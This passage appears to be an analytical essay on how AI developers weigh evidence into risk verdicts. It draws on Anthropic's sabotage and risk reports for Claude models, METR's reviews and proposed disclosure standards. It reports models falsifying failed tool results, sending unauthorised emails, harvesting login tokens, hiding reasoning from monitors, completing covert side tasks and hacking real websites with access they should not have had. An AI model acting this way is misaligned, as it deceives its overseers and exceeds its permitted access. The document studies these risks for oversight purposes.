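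Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, mixes all three kinds of argument. The main findings are:

| Question | Evidence for low risk | Evidence against, or gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have dangerous goals? | Earlier models saw wide use without warning signs, and this one misbehaves about as rarely as the best recent models | It sometimes sent unauthorised emails, collected login tokens aggressively and falsified the results of failed tools |
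| Could training have produced such goals? | An AI grader gave no training environment more than 18 out of 100 for encouraging power-seeking | The grader was an earlier Claude model, and it failed to run on a few environments |
| Could the model hide them? | It completed a secret side task in only 18% of attempts under monitoring, and it makes careless errors | It was significantly better at such tasks than earlier models, and a second test was too weak to be informative |
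| Would an audit find them? | In two exercises, auditors detected all seven models that researchers had trained to misbehave | In another, an automated audit missed three of ten planted quirks, and all the exercises used weaker models |
| Would safeguards stop the model? | Anthropic monitors internal use, restricts access and reviews code | Automatic monitors miss some internal uses and all external ones, and nobody has tested them end to end |

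The 18% figure shows why a finding can be weighed only against a specific claim. Anthropic infers that a model with a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". That is reasonable if the model has to succeed many times. If attempts were independent, it would succeed five times in a row only about 0.02% of the time. But a plan that needs one secret action would work nearly one time in five, and Anthropic's list of dangers includes plans that need few actions. Anthropic says the test does not provide strong evidence.

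### The route to "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic reaches its verdict in stages. It argues that its training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals that a model pursues consistently, that the alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in this model, and that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them. It considers none of these claims sufficient alone, but concludes from all three that the model is very unlikely to have such goals.

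The report expresses less confidence that the model never misbehaves in rare situations that nobody tested. For those situations, it relies on safeguards and on the model's limited ability to make long, complex plans without writing them down. Finally, it examines eight pathways to catastrophe, such as hiding backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of future models.

Anthropic calls its prior expectations, alignment findings, capability findings and safeguards "all load-bearing for most risk pathways", and says that a substantial change in any one of them could substantially increase the risk. This is close to multiplying doubts together, where harm occurs only if several protections fail. In an invented example, if there is a 5% chance that training produced a dangerous goal, a 10% chance that the assessment missed it, and a 10% chance that the safeguards then fail, the risk is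 0.05%. But a model that can fool the assessment may also be good at fooling monitors. If that raises the chance that the safeguards fail to 50%, the risk is 0.25%.

Anthropic uses verbal ratings as weights. For each pathway, it rates how much reassurance comes from the model's lack of inclination to misbehave and how much comes from monitoring. It rates the reassurance from lack of inclination "strong" for three pathways and "moderate" for five, and the reassurance from monitoring "moderate" for five and "weak" for three. The least reassuring combination is for a persistent rogue deployment, where a model keeps running inside the company without authorisation. For this pathway, Anthropic rates lack of inclination as "moderate" reassurance and monitoring as "weak", and lists no other mitigating factor.

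Anthropic gives no rule for turning these ratings into the overall verdict. Readers cannot tell whether "moderate" and "weak" together are enough for a risk to count as very low, or how the eight risks add up. If each were 0.05%, the total could be as high as 0.4%. Anthropic does explain that pathways need less protection of their own when a model would struggle to carry them out undetected. It also says that limits on the model's abilities support many of the arguments but are not included in the ratings, so readers cannot calculate the verdict from the ratings alone.

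Anthropic takes opposing findings one at a time and asks whether each could change the conclusion. It attributes the unauthorised emails and similar behaviour to "the simple goal of completing assigned tasks". It finds the model's improved stealth concerning, but not enough to significantly undermine its other conclusions. It considers the risk from evaluation awareness "adequately managed at the current level of capability".

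In the terms of Assurance 2.0, these are residual doubts that the team has accepted, though Anthropic states no threshold for accepting them. Somebody also needs to judge the doubts together, because they interact. A clean alignment assessment is less informative if the model both recognises some tests and has become better at secret tasks than if only one of these is true.

### Why METR agreed with a verdict whose argument it found weak

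METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 report and a revised version from 3 March. It recommends that readers use the first review, which covers the report as METR originally received it. In that review, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" and also found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments.

METR mainly disagreed about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning how likely the assessment is to detect misbehaviour that exists. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also noted that the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested that it might have missed more.

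METR could still agree partly because "very low" covers a range of probabilities. In the invented example above, raising the chance that the assessment misses a dangerous goal from 10% to 40% raises the risk from 0.05% to 0.2%. Two assessors could disagree by that factor of four and both write "very low". Their disagreement would matter more for the next model, because if evaluation awareness increased, the assessor who already doubted the tests would probably change her verdict first.

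METR also used evidence from outside Anthropic's argument. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability, and METR said it would have been less confident otherwise. So METR's agreement does not show that the evidence in the February document was sufficient. Those weeks of public use also could not have justified Anthropic's decision to release the model, because they came after it.

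Those weeks are better evidence against some kinds of misalignment than others. A model that misbehaved carelessly might well have caused an incident by then, so the lack of one is useful evidence against that kind, but a patient model would probably have caused none. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that a model could decide to act only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months, although it considers this very unlikely without earlier failures that would have given a warning. Some of the eight pathways, such as poisoning a future model's training data, might also take more than a few weeks to have visible effects.

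METR agreed with Anthropic on the category, but partly for different reasons, and it identified the part of Anthropic's argument that it trusted least. Its agreement therefore does not confirm the whole argument.

### A survey of 16 staff

Anthropic also had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Most of Anthropic's automated tests were saturated, meaning that the model scored too well for them to help rule out the capability. The decision therefore rested mainly on an internal survey. None of the 16 participants believed that better tools and surrounding software could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

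The survey's result of 0 out of 16 is weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, the result would be compatible with up to about 17% of all staff holding the opposite view, at the usual 95% confidence level. Colleagues also use the same tools, talk to one another and may share the same mistakes, so their answers, like those of the panel of language models, may provide much less evidence than 16 independent judgments would. They might also find it awkward to say that a model could do a colleague's job, or that their employer had crossed a safety threshold.

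The participants agreed much less about how useful the model was. They estimated that it raised productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. Participants who gave the same answer about replacing a researcher may therefore have disagreed about whether the model was a modest aid or multiplied output eightfold.

Some of the other evidence pointed the opposite way. In a test where models have to speed up a piece of code, Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster, above Anthropic's threshold of 300 times, which represented 40 hours of expert work. The speedup was more than twice as large with a new software setup as with the standard one, so Anthropic suspected that the model was limited more by its tools than by its basic abilities.

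Saturated tests should make an assessor less confident that a model is below the threshold. They cannot distinguish a model just below the threshold from one above it, since both would get top scores. But a model far below the threshold would have failed some of them, so saturation rules out the most reassuring possibility. Anthropic acknowledged that its case was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that the margin was unclear.

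Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered several kinds of risk, and argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research in any field was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. A verdict can be correct without adequate support, but readers then have little reason to believe it beyond their trust in the developer.

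### One category for two different models

Two months after the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic published a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The evidence had worsened in at least one respect. Anthropic had supported its verdict on Opus 4.6 partly by saying that the model had not appeared to try to hide any of its known misbehaviour from a monitor that could read its reasoning. In earlier versions of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had seen "active obfuscation in rare cases". It judged that this did not significantly raise the risk of seriously harmful actions.

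Readers can at least learn from the comparison with previous models that the risk has risen, which the repeated phrase alone would not have shown. But "higher" doesn't show how close the model is to the next category, so readers could not have known whether one more bad finding would change the verdict.

### Why "very low" became "low" in August 2026

Anthropic published its next full risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. The report raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The evidence, the definitions and the way of weighing the evidence had all changed since February, and any of these could explain the new rating.

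The new definitions are the least likely cause. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) replaces "sabotage" with "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and makes eight claims where the Opus 4.6 argument made four. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the new threat model excludes honest mistakes. The Opus 4.6 report had included such mistakes in high-stakes situations, so excluding them should lower the estimated risk if it has any effect.

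The August argument also comes closer to a formula than its predecessor. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic divides the risk by type of misalignment and describes each part as the product of three things:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The claims then fill in the formula with words:

| Source of risk | Likelihood or expected harm | Is the harm likely to be prevented? |
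|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown severe misalignment that appears across many contexts | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately | Risk is low | Not stated separately |

Two further claims support the whole argument. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the other is that Anthropic has considered enough threats.

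The formula is clearer than a list of ratings, but its words can stand for very different probabilities. In the third row, if "very unlikely" means a 10% chance that such misalignment exists and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that its harm is prevented, the chance that the misalignment exists and its harm goes unprevented is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%. If the words mean 1% and 80%, it is 0.2%, a twentieth as much. Mowshowitz also doubts that the factors are independent. If widespread misalignment is still unknown, it has already escaped detection, so he thinks Anthropic is unlikely to have prevented the harm.

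Anthropic attributed its higher verdict to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", not to a worse result from this argument. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes this explanation, in which Anthropic also said that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Mowshowitz describes the increase as a precaution in response to greater uncertainty.

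In those incidents, models that were supposed to be attacking practice targets hacked real websites through internet access they should not have had. Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises. In one case, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make that evidence clearer, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

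Anthropic raised the estimate because the incidents were new evidence that increased the uncertainty. The Next Web's statement that it did so "to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence" is therefore misleading. The weighing had a new final step, in which the incidents could change the verdict without changing the argument's conclusion.

This makes sense if we separate the risk stated in a claim from confidence in that claim. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 2% if it is not. With 98% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 0.05%. If the incidents reduce that confidence to 90%, the overall risk is about 0.21%, four times as high, although the argument still gives 0.01%. (These figures are invented.)

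However, the incidents are also evidence about specific claims in Anthropic's argument. They are examples of known misalignment, and Anthropic missed them when they happened. It found them only when it reviewed past evaluations after similar events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz therefore asks how sure Anthropic can be that it would notice the warning signs its argument relies on. If Anthropic had lowered its confidence in those specific claims, instead of making a general allowance for uncertainty, readers could see what would have to improve before the verdict returned to "very low".

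Mowshowitz also points out that the argument may never have supported "very low". Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk cannot be lower than the risk from one source. The first two rows of the table avoid this problem because prevention further reduces an expected harm that is already low, but the fourth row has no separate prevention step. Either "low" has a looser meaning there, or the overall verdict should have been at least "low" even without the incidents.

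### A gap that changed an earlier verdict

In the August report, Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating of one of its chemical and biological risks from very low to low, because classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on its platforms for human feedback. According to The Next Web, the gap lasted eleven months, during which about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges.

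Anthropic used another Claude model to search every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safeguard tests. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

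The search gives some evidence that the gap caused no harm, although it could have missed conversations that the model failed to flag. But the gap also showed that Anthropic could overlook a large problem for months, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic now thinks it more likely that other such problems remain undetected. This is an undercutting objection to the February assessment, which had not considered the platforms, and it matters more than the favourable search results.

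### Verdicts by threshold and by comparison

Some verdicts depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the assessor also needs a rule for doubtful cases. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical cyber capability, the level above High in its safety framework. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that it was treating Astra as its first Critical model.

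"We cannot rule it out" and "we have not shown it" can describe the same evidence, so the verdict can depend on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is above the threshold. The developer can treat the model as below the threshold if the burden is on those who say it is dangerous, but has to apply the stricter safeguards if the burden is on those who say it is safe.

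The costs of the two possible mistakes can help to decide where the burden should lie. An assessor should prefer the stricter safeguards when

p > f / (f + m)

where p is the probability that the model is above the threshold, f is the cost of applying the safeguards needlessly, and m is the cost of leaving them out when they are needed. If the second mistake is twenty times as costly as the first, the limit is 1/21, or about 5%. A developer should then act well before it thinks that the model is probably dangerous.

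Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4.6 fell between these two positions. Anthropic did not believe the model had crossed the research-automation threshold, but it found a "clean rule-out" difficult. To avoid relying on such difficult and subjective judgements, it had already committed to writing sabotage reports to the higher standard for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 therefore received part of the response required for a model above the threshold.

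The wording of a threshold can also determine the verdict. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's old threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same evidence might have led to a different verdict. Mowshowitz accepts that developers may sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but he wants them to honour their thresholds even when they think crossing one should not count.

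A developer can also reach a verdict by comparing a new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's May 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall from its risk evaluations that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. This avoids repeating a long assessment, but the new verdict is only as reliable as the older one. If Anthropic later raises its risk estimate for the more capable model, it has to reconsider every model that it cleared by comparison. Comparing capabilities also doesn't show whether the new model is as well aligned, since a weaker model might be more inclined to misbehave.

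### What reviewers had access to

An outside assessor can write the verdict instead of the developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A single assessor can apply the same standard to several companies, which makes the verdicts easier to compare, but the assessor still depends on the companies for information.

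METR's access to Anthropic's evidence has varied. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR had an unredacted report and other materials. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR did not change any conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. Reviewers with only the report can judge whether its conclusion follows from the evidence it presents, but they may be unable to tell what it leaves out.

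A reviewer with wider access did find omissions. Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. In a 24-minute review, the model wrote that the misalignment section was candid and largely faithful, but that one part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. It added that Anthropic's staff had disagreed about whether the rating should go up, and that each view had senior supporters.

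Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said it would have been worthwhile, with more time, to address the failed mechanism and the leaks in more detail. It published the report with the "low" verdict unchanged. Mythos 5's review opens with an acknowledgment of its conflict of interest, since the assessment under review covered Claude models, including Mythos 5. The leaks also weaken the alignment evidence directly, because a model trained on an evaluation may pass it whatever its goals are.

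## What should a safety case or evaluation report disclose about its verdict?

A developer publishes a verdict to justify a decision, usually to release a model or to keep using it. Readers can judge whether the verdict justifies the decision only if they know how much confidence the decision requires. The required confidence depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model and how bad it would be to hold back a safe one.

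### How much confidence does release require?

Suppose, using invented figures, that deploying an unsafe model does 1,000 units of harm, deploying a safe one brings 10 units of benefit, and holding the model back does neither. Under the same rule as for stricter safeguards, the developer should hold the model back if the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 10 / 1,010, or about 1%, so release requires about 99% confidence in the safety claim.

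In the example with six findings about one model, multiplying the likelihood ratios gave 80% confidence if the findings were independent and 50% if test recognition had weakened the tests. The expected loss from deployment is 192 units at 80% and 495 at 50%, so the developer should hold the model back either way and does not need to settle the dispute about dependence. The dispute matters when the confidence required for deployment lies between the two results, which happens here if the harm from a wrongful deployment is between one and four times the benefit of a rightful one. If the harm is 20 units and the benefit is 10, for example, the threshold is 67%, and the developer would deploy at 80% confidence but not at 50%.

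A 99% threshold is hard to reach. In Barrett and colleagues' incident-response example, each of the seven inputs would have to be about 99.86%. The threshold is higher if the developer can wait. If three more months of testing would settle the question and the delay would lose only 1 of the 10 units, deploying now is worthwhile only above 1,000 / 1,001, or 99.9%.

The figure of 1,000 also needs explaining, because a safety claim can be false without leading to disaster. To calculate the overall risk as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, readers need the confidence in the argument, the risk if it is right and the risk if it is wrong. Developers can easily omit the last, since most of a safety case explains why the argument is right.

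### What a reader needs to check a verdict

Readers who want to check how a developer reached its verdict need eight things:

1. The claim and the threshold, with the date when the developer fixed them. A team that sets the threshold after seeing the results can choose one that the model passes. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, ask developers to state which scores would indicate a dangerous capability and whether they chose those scores before testing.
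2. The evidence on both sides, including findings that the developer explained away. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Even with an outside evaluator, the two sides may disagree about which findings belong in the summary, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns. It recommends that evaluators keep editorial control and explain whether any redactions affect their conclusions.
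3. Shared sources, meaning which findings come from the same tests, tools or people. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether ten favourable results are worth ten or one. Objections can depend on one another too. Barrett and colleagues note that confirming one objection may make another more likely, or may force a redesign that removes it.
4. Which objection weakens which finding. A general warning that the model may recognise tests does not tell readers that three of the four favourable findings came from tests. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each objection, with fields for the part of the system it affects and the conditions in which it applies.
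5. The combination rule. In a sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, a model moves to a higher risk tier if it meets at least three of five conditions. One is that it raises novices' performance by 30 percentage points, and another is that testers get past its safeguards 40% of the time. A model with figures of 80 points and 95% would stay in the lower tier if it met none of the other three. Publishing a rule does not make it a good one, but it lets readers find this kind of weakness.
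6. The result under at least one other reasonable rule. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, show why with the scoring of a single test. On a multiple-choice version of a virology test, OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When the test's makers later required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader who had only the first result would have seen no progress.
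7. Unresolved objections, with the reason for accepting each one. Gohar and colleagues also want developers to keep the exchange of challenges and replies, since a rejected objection can be as informative as an accepted one.
8. The findings that would change the verdict. Reed and colleagues found no concrete conditions of this kind in the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the STREAM standard. Such findings may arrive after release. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, estimate how much effort it takes to evade a model's safeguards, then use a numerical model of misuse to keep updating the risk during deployment.

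### What existing proposals cover

None of the three proposals in the table covers the whole list.

| Item | McCaslin and colleagues | Gohar and colleagues | Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and threshold | Yes | No | Partly: they define "unacceptable risk" |
| Evidence on both sides | Partly | Objections only | Partly |
| Shared sources | No | No | Discussed, but not required |
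| Which objection weakens what | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Combination rule | Yes, or each test's importance in words | No | Yes |
| Result under another rule | No | No | In a worked example only |
| Unresolved objections | Notable disagreements only | Yes | Yes |
| What would change the verdict | Yes | Partly: triggers for a new review | Yes |

Shared sources and the result under another rule are covered least well, although they matter most in the six-item example. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately assess only the quality of reporting, so a model report could meet all 28 of their criteria and still reach a bad verdict. The first version of their criteria also covers only benchmark tests, not experiments with human users or attempts to break safeguards.

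Other proposals have a different scope. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) sets out what reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, would need to check five types of safety claim. *Evaluation Cards* describes a format for reporting test results and a tool that applies it to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, revealing systematic gaps. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, states that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for reports on internal use that describe safeguards and residual risks. A developer could describe both fully without explaining how it weighed them.

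### Informing the people who decide

Executives and regulators may have little time or technical training. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving them a diagram that rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. They use "agreement" to mean that assessors with different incentives have reached the same view. They also prefer "a 10% chance of harm" to "a 90% chance of no harm", because people tend to accept more risk when they read the second version.

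The diagram would show an executive that a sound argument has a low confidence figure, which should prompt questions. But the executive would have to combine four ratings without a rule, and two executives could make opposite decisions from the same diagram. The diagram should therefore also show the threshold and which side of it the result falls on.

A decision-maker can also receive a complete report and not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that time pressure and AI-written documents make this more likely. They propose that decision-makers write a "personal understanding statement", a small safety case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and how it was framed. For each, the decision-maker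 must show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and must say what they have not understood and whether it matters.

This proposal is most relevant to unresolved objections and to what would change the verdict. In the six-item example, an assessor might ask an executive to predict how the verdict would change if the model recognised every test. An executive who answered that one of the six findings would get slightly worse would have missed the dependence between them. The proposal also involves checking whether simplifications in the argument, such as treating the six findings as independent, are "true enough" for the decision. The researchers devised tests of understanding for a fictional robotics company but have not yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows whether the tests would distinguish people who make good decisions from people who merely talk fluently.

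### Which objections to resolve first

A list of unresolved objections is more useful if it shows which ones matter most. Barrett and colleagues put objections to the logic of the argument first, then those that would require the largest changes to the system or the argument. They rank the rest by a score:

score = (Wp × probability + Wi × impact) / (We × effort)

Probability is the chance that the objection is right, impact is how much confidence in the top-level claim would rise if the team refuted it, and effort is the work needed to settle it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Ws are weights.

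In the incident-response example, one objection is that novel attacks have gone undetected for weeks in the past, with probability 0.75, impact 0.08 and effort 0.6. Another is that executives have ignored shutdown protocols under pressure, with probability 0.65, impact 0.03 and effort 0.8. With every weight set to 1, the first scores 1.38 and the second 0.85, so the team should investigate detection first. No positive weights could reverse this order, because the first objection is more likely to be right, has more impact and takes less effort.

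The formula has two faults that could mislead a team in closer cases. First, Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team with few resources might give effort more weight, but the effort weight, We, divides every score by the same number, so it never changes the ranking. Second, because the formula adds probability to impact, a likely objection can score high even if it doesn't matter. An objection with probability 0.9, no impact and effort 0.6 would score 1.5 and rank above both of the others. Barrett and colleagues notice that the impact values are far smaller than the probabilities, and advise teams to test how much the weights affect the result.

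### Testing how far a verdict depends on the method

Statisticians face the same problem when they build composite indicators, such as indices that rank countries on many measures. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends recalculating an index with different indicators, weights and aggregation methods to see how much the ranking changes. In the British government's *Multi-criteria analysis: a manual* (2009), a guide to decisions with several objectives, the last step of the procedure is to check whether other weights or preferences would change the order of the options.

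An assessor can apply the same approach to a safety claim in four steps:

1. Remove each finding in turn and recalculate. A large change shows which findings deserve the closest checking.
2. Merge findings that share a source or a weakness, and give the group one likelihood ratio.
3. Vary the weights, the ratios and the prior over the range that informed people might defend.
4. Switch to another rule, using the same judgements.

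For the six-item example, the calculation that treats all the findings as independent and starts from even odds gives these results:

| Change | Odds for the claim | Confidence | Decision at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 80% | Hold back |
| Remove the behavioural audit | 1 to 1 | 50% | Hold back |
| Remove the unauthorised action | 12 to 1 | 92% | Hold back |
| Halve or double any one ratio | 2 to 1 or 8 to 1 | 67% or 89% | Hold back |
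| Merge the test results | 1 to 1 | 50% | Hold back |
| Start from 98% instead of 50% | 196 to 1 | 99.5% | Deploy |
| Start from 98% and merge the test results | 49 to 1 | 98% | Hold back |

If the assessor starts from even odds, none of the changes alters the decision. The treatment of dependence affects the decision only if the assessor was already very confident before seeing the evidence. A developer that trusts its training methods might well start from 98%, so the report should state the prior and test whether the decision depends on it. Assessors should also try some changes together because, as the last two rows show, a change that makes no difference alone can matter in combination with another.

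It often helps to calculate how far an input would have to move to change the decision. If the assessor starts from even odds, the merged test results would need a ratio of 150 to reach the threshold, which is a hundred times her estimate of 1.5. She can therefore be quite unsure about the estimate and still be sure of the decision. If she adds scores instead, the total turns negative once objections count for more than about 1.7 times as much as supporting findings. Many people would accept such a weight, so the favourable total is fragile.

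The effect of switching rules is harder to interpret, because a count of four findings to two or a score of +2 cannot be compared with a 99% threshold. An assessor who uses a count or score has to say in advance what value would justify deployment, and why.

### A sample disclosure

A developer could report the six-item example in half a page. This version assumes the model is already in limited use and the developer is considering a wider release.

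| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model has no hidden harmful goal. |
| Threshold | 99% confidence, fixed on 1 March before testing. A wrongful release costs 1,000 and a rightful one gains 10. |
| Evidence for, with likelihood ratios | Behavioural audit (4), internal probes (2), written reasoning (1.5), deployment without a major incident (2) |
| Evidence against | Signs of recognising tests (1/2), one unauthorised action (1/3) |
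| Shared sources | The audit, the probes and the written reasoning all come from tests. |
| Undercutting objection | Test recognition weakens all three test results. Their joint ratio falls from 12 to 1.5, which replaces the separate 1/2. |
| Main rule and result | Multiply the ratios, starting from even odds: 1.5 × 2 × 1/3 = 1, or 50% |
| Other rules | Treating the findings as independent gives 80%. A veto gives "not established". |
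| Sensitivity | Starting from 98% and treating the findings as independent gives 99.5%, which would reverse the decision. |
| Unresolved objections | How often the model recognises tests; why it took the unauthorised action |
| Decision | Do not widen the release. |
| What would change the decision | A harmless explanation of the unauthorised action, together with new tests that the model cannot recognise and that have a joint ratio above about 33 |

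According to the last entry, explaining the unauthorised action would raise confidence only to 75%, which is not enough, so the developer should put most of its effort into better tests.

### Cost, false precision and choosing the rule

McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work their standard adds, and they found that a few sentences could satisfy many of its criteria. Developers may still object that these disclosures take too long. The calculations in the sample take minutes once somebody has judged the findings, but judging dependence takes longer, because six findings form 15 pairs and fifty form 1,225. An assessor can limit the work by grouping findings that share a source and closely examining only the groups that could change the decision.

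Some details may also be too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold them from the public if they share them with an independent party, who then confirms this in the report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that extra demands from outside scrutiny may make developers less willing to take part in voluntary assessments.

The numbers may also look more exact than they are. Publishing both 50% and 80% reduces this risk because it shows readers how much the result depends on one judgement, which a single figure of 80% would hide. Assessors who prefer words can run the same checks and report, for example, that the verdict stays the same unless the tests are far more informative than anyone believes.

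The most serious objection is that a developer could calculate results under several rules and put the most favourable one in the summary. Suppose an unsafe model has a one in five chance of passing under any single rule. If the developer tries five rules and their errors are independent, the model has a 67% chance of passing at least one. Rules that use the same evidence tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower, but still above one in five unless the rules always agreed.

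Clinical researchers deal with a similar temptation by naming a trial's main outcome in advance. A developer could likewise name its main rule before testing, file it with an outside body and report the other rules only as checks. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to change its interpretation if new factors emerge, as long as it says so. An outsider should choose at least one of the other rules, because the developer could otherwise pick rules that it knows will agree with the main one.

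Requiring a model to pass under every reported rule would prevent this kind of selection, but it would also give the developer a reason to report as few rules as possible, because each additional rule could only make the verdict worse. It would be better to require the developer to disclose in the summary when the main rule and an alternative give results on opposite sides of the threshold, and to identify the judgement that causes the difference, such as how far the tests share a weakness.
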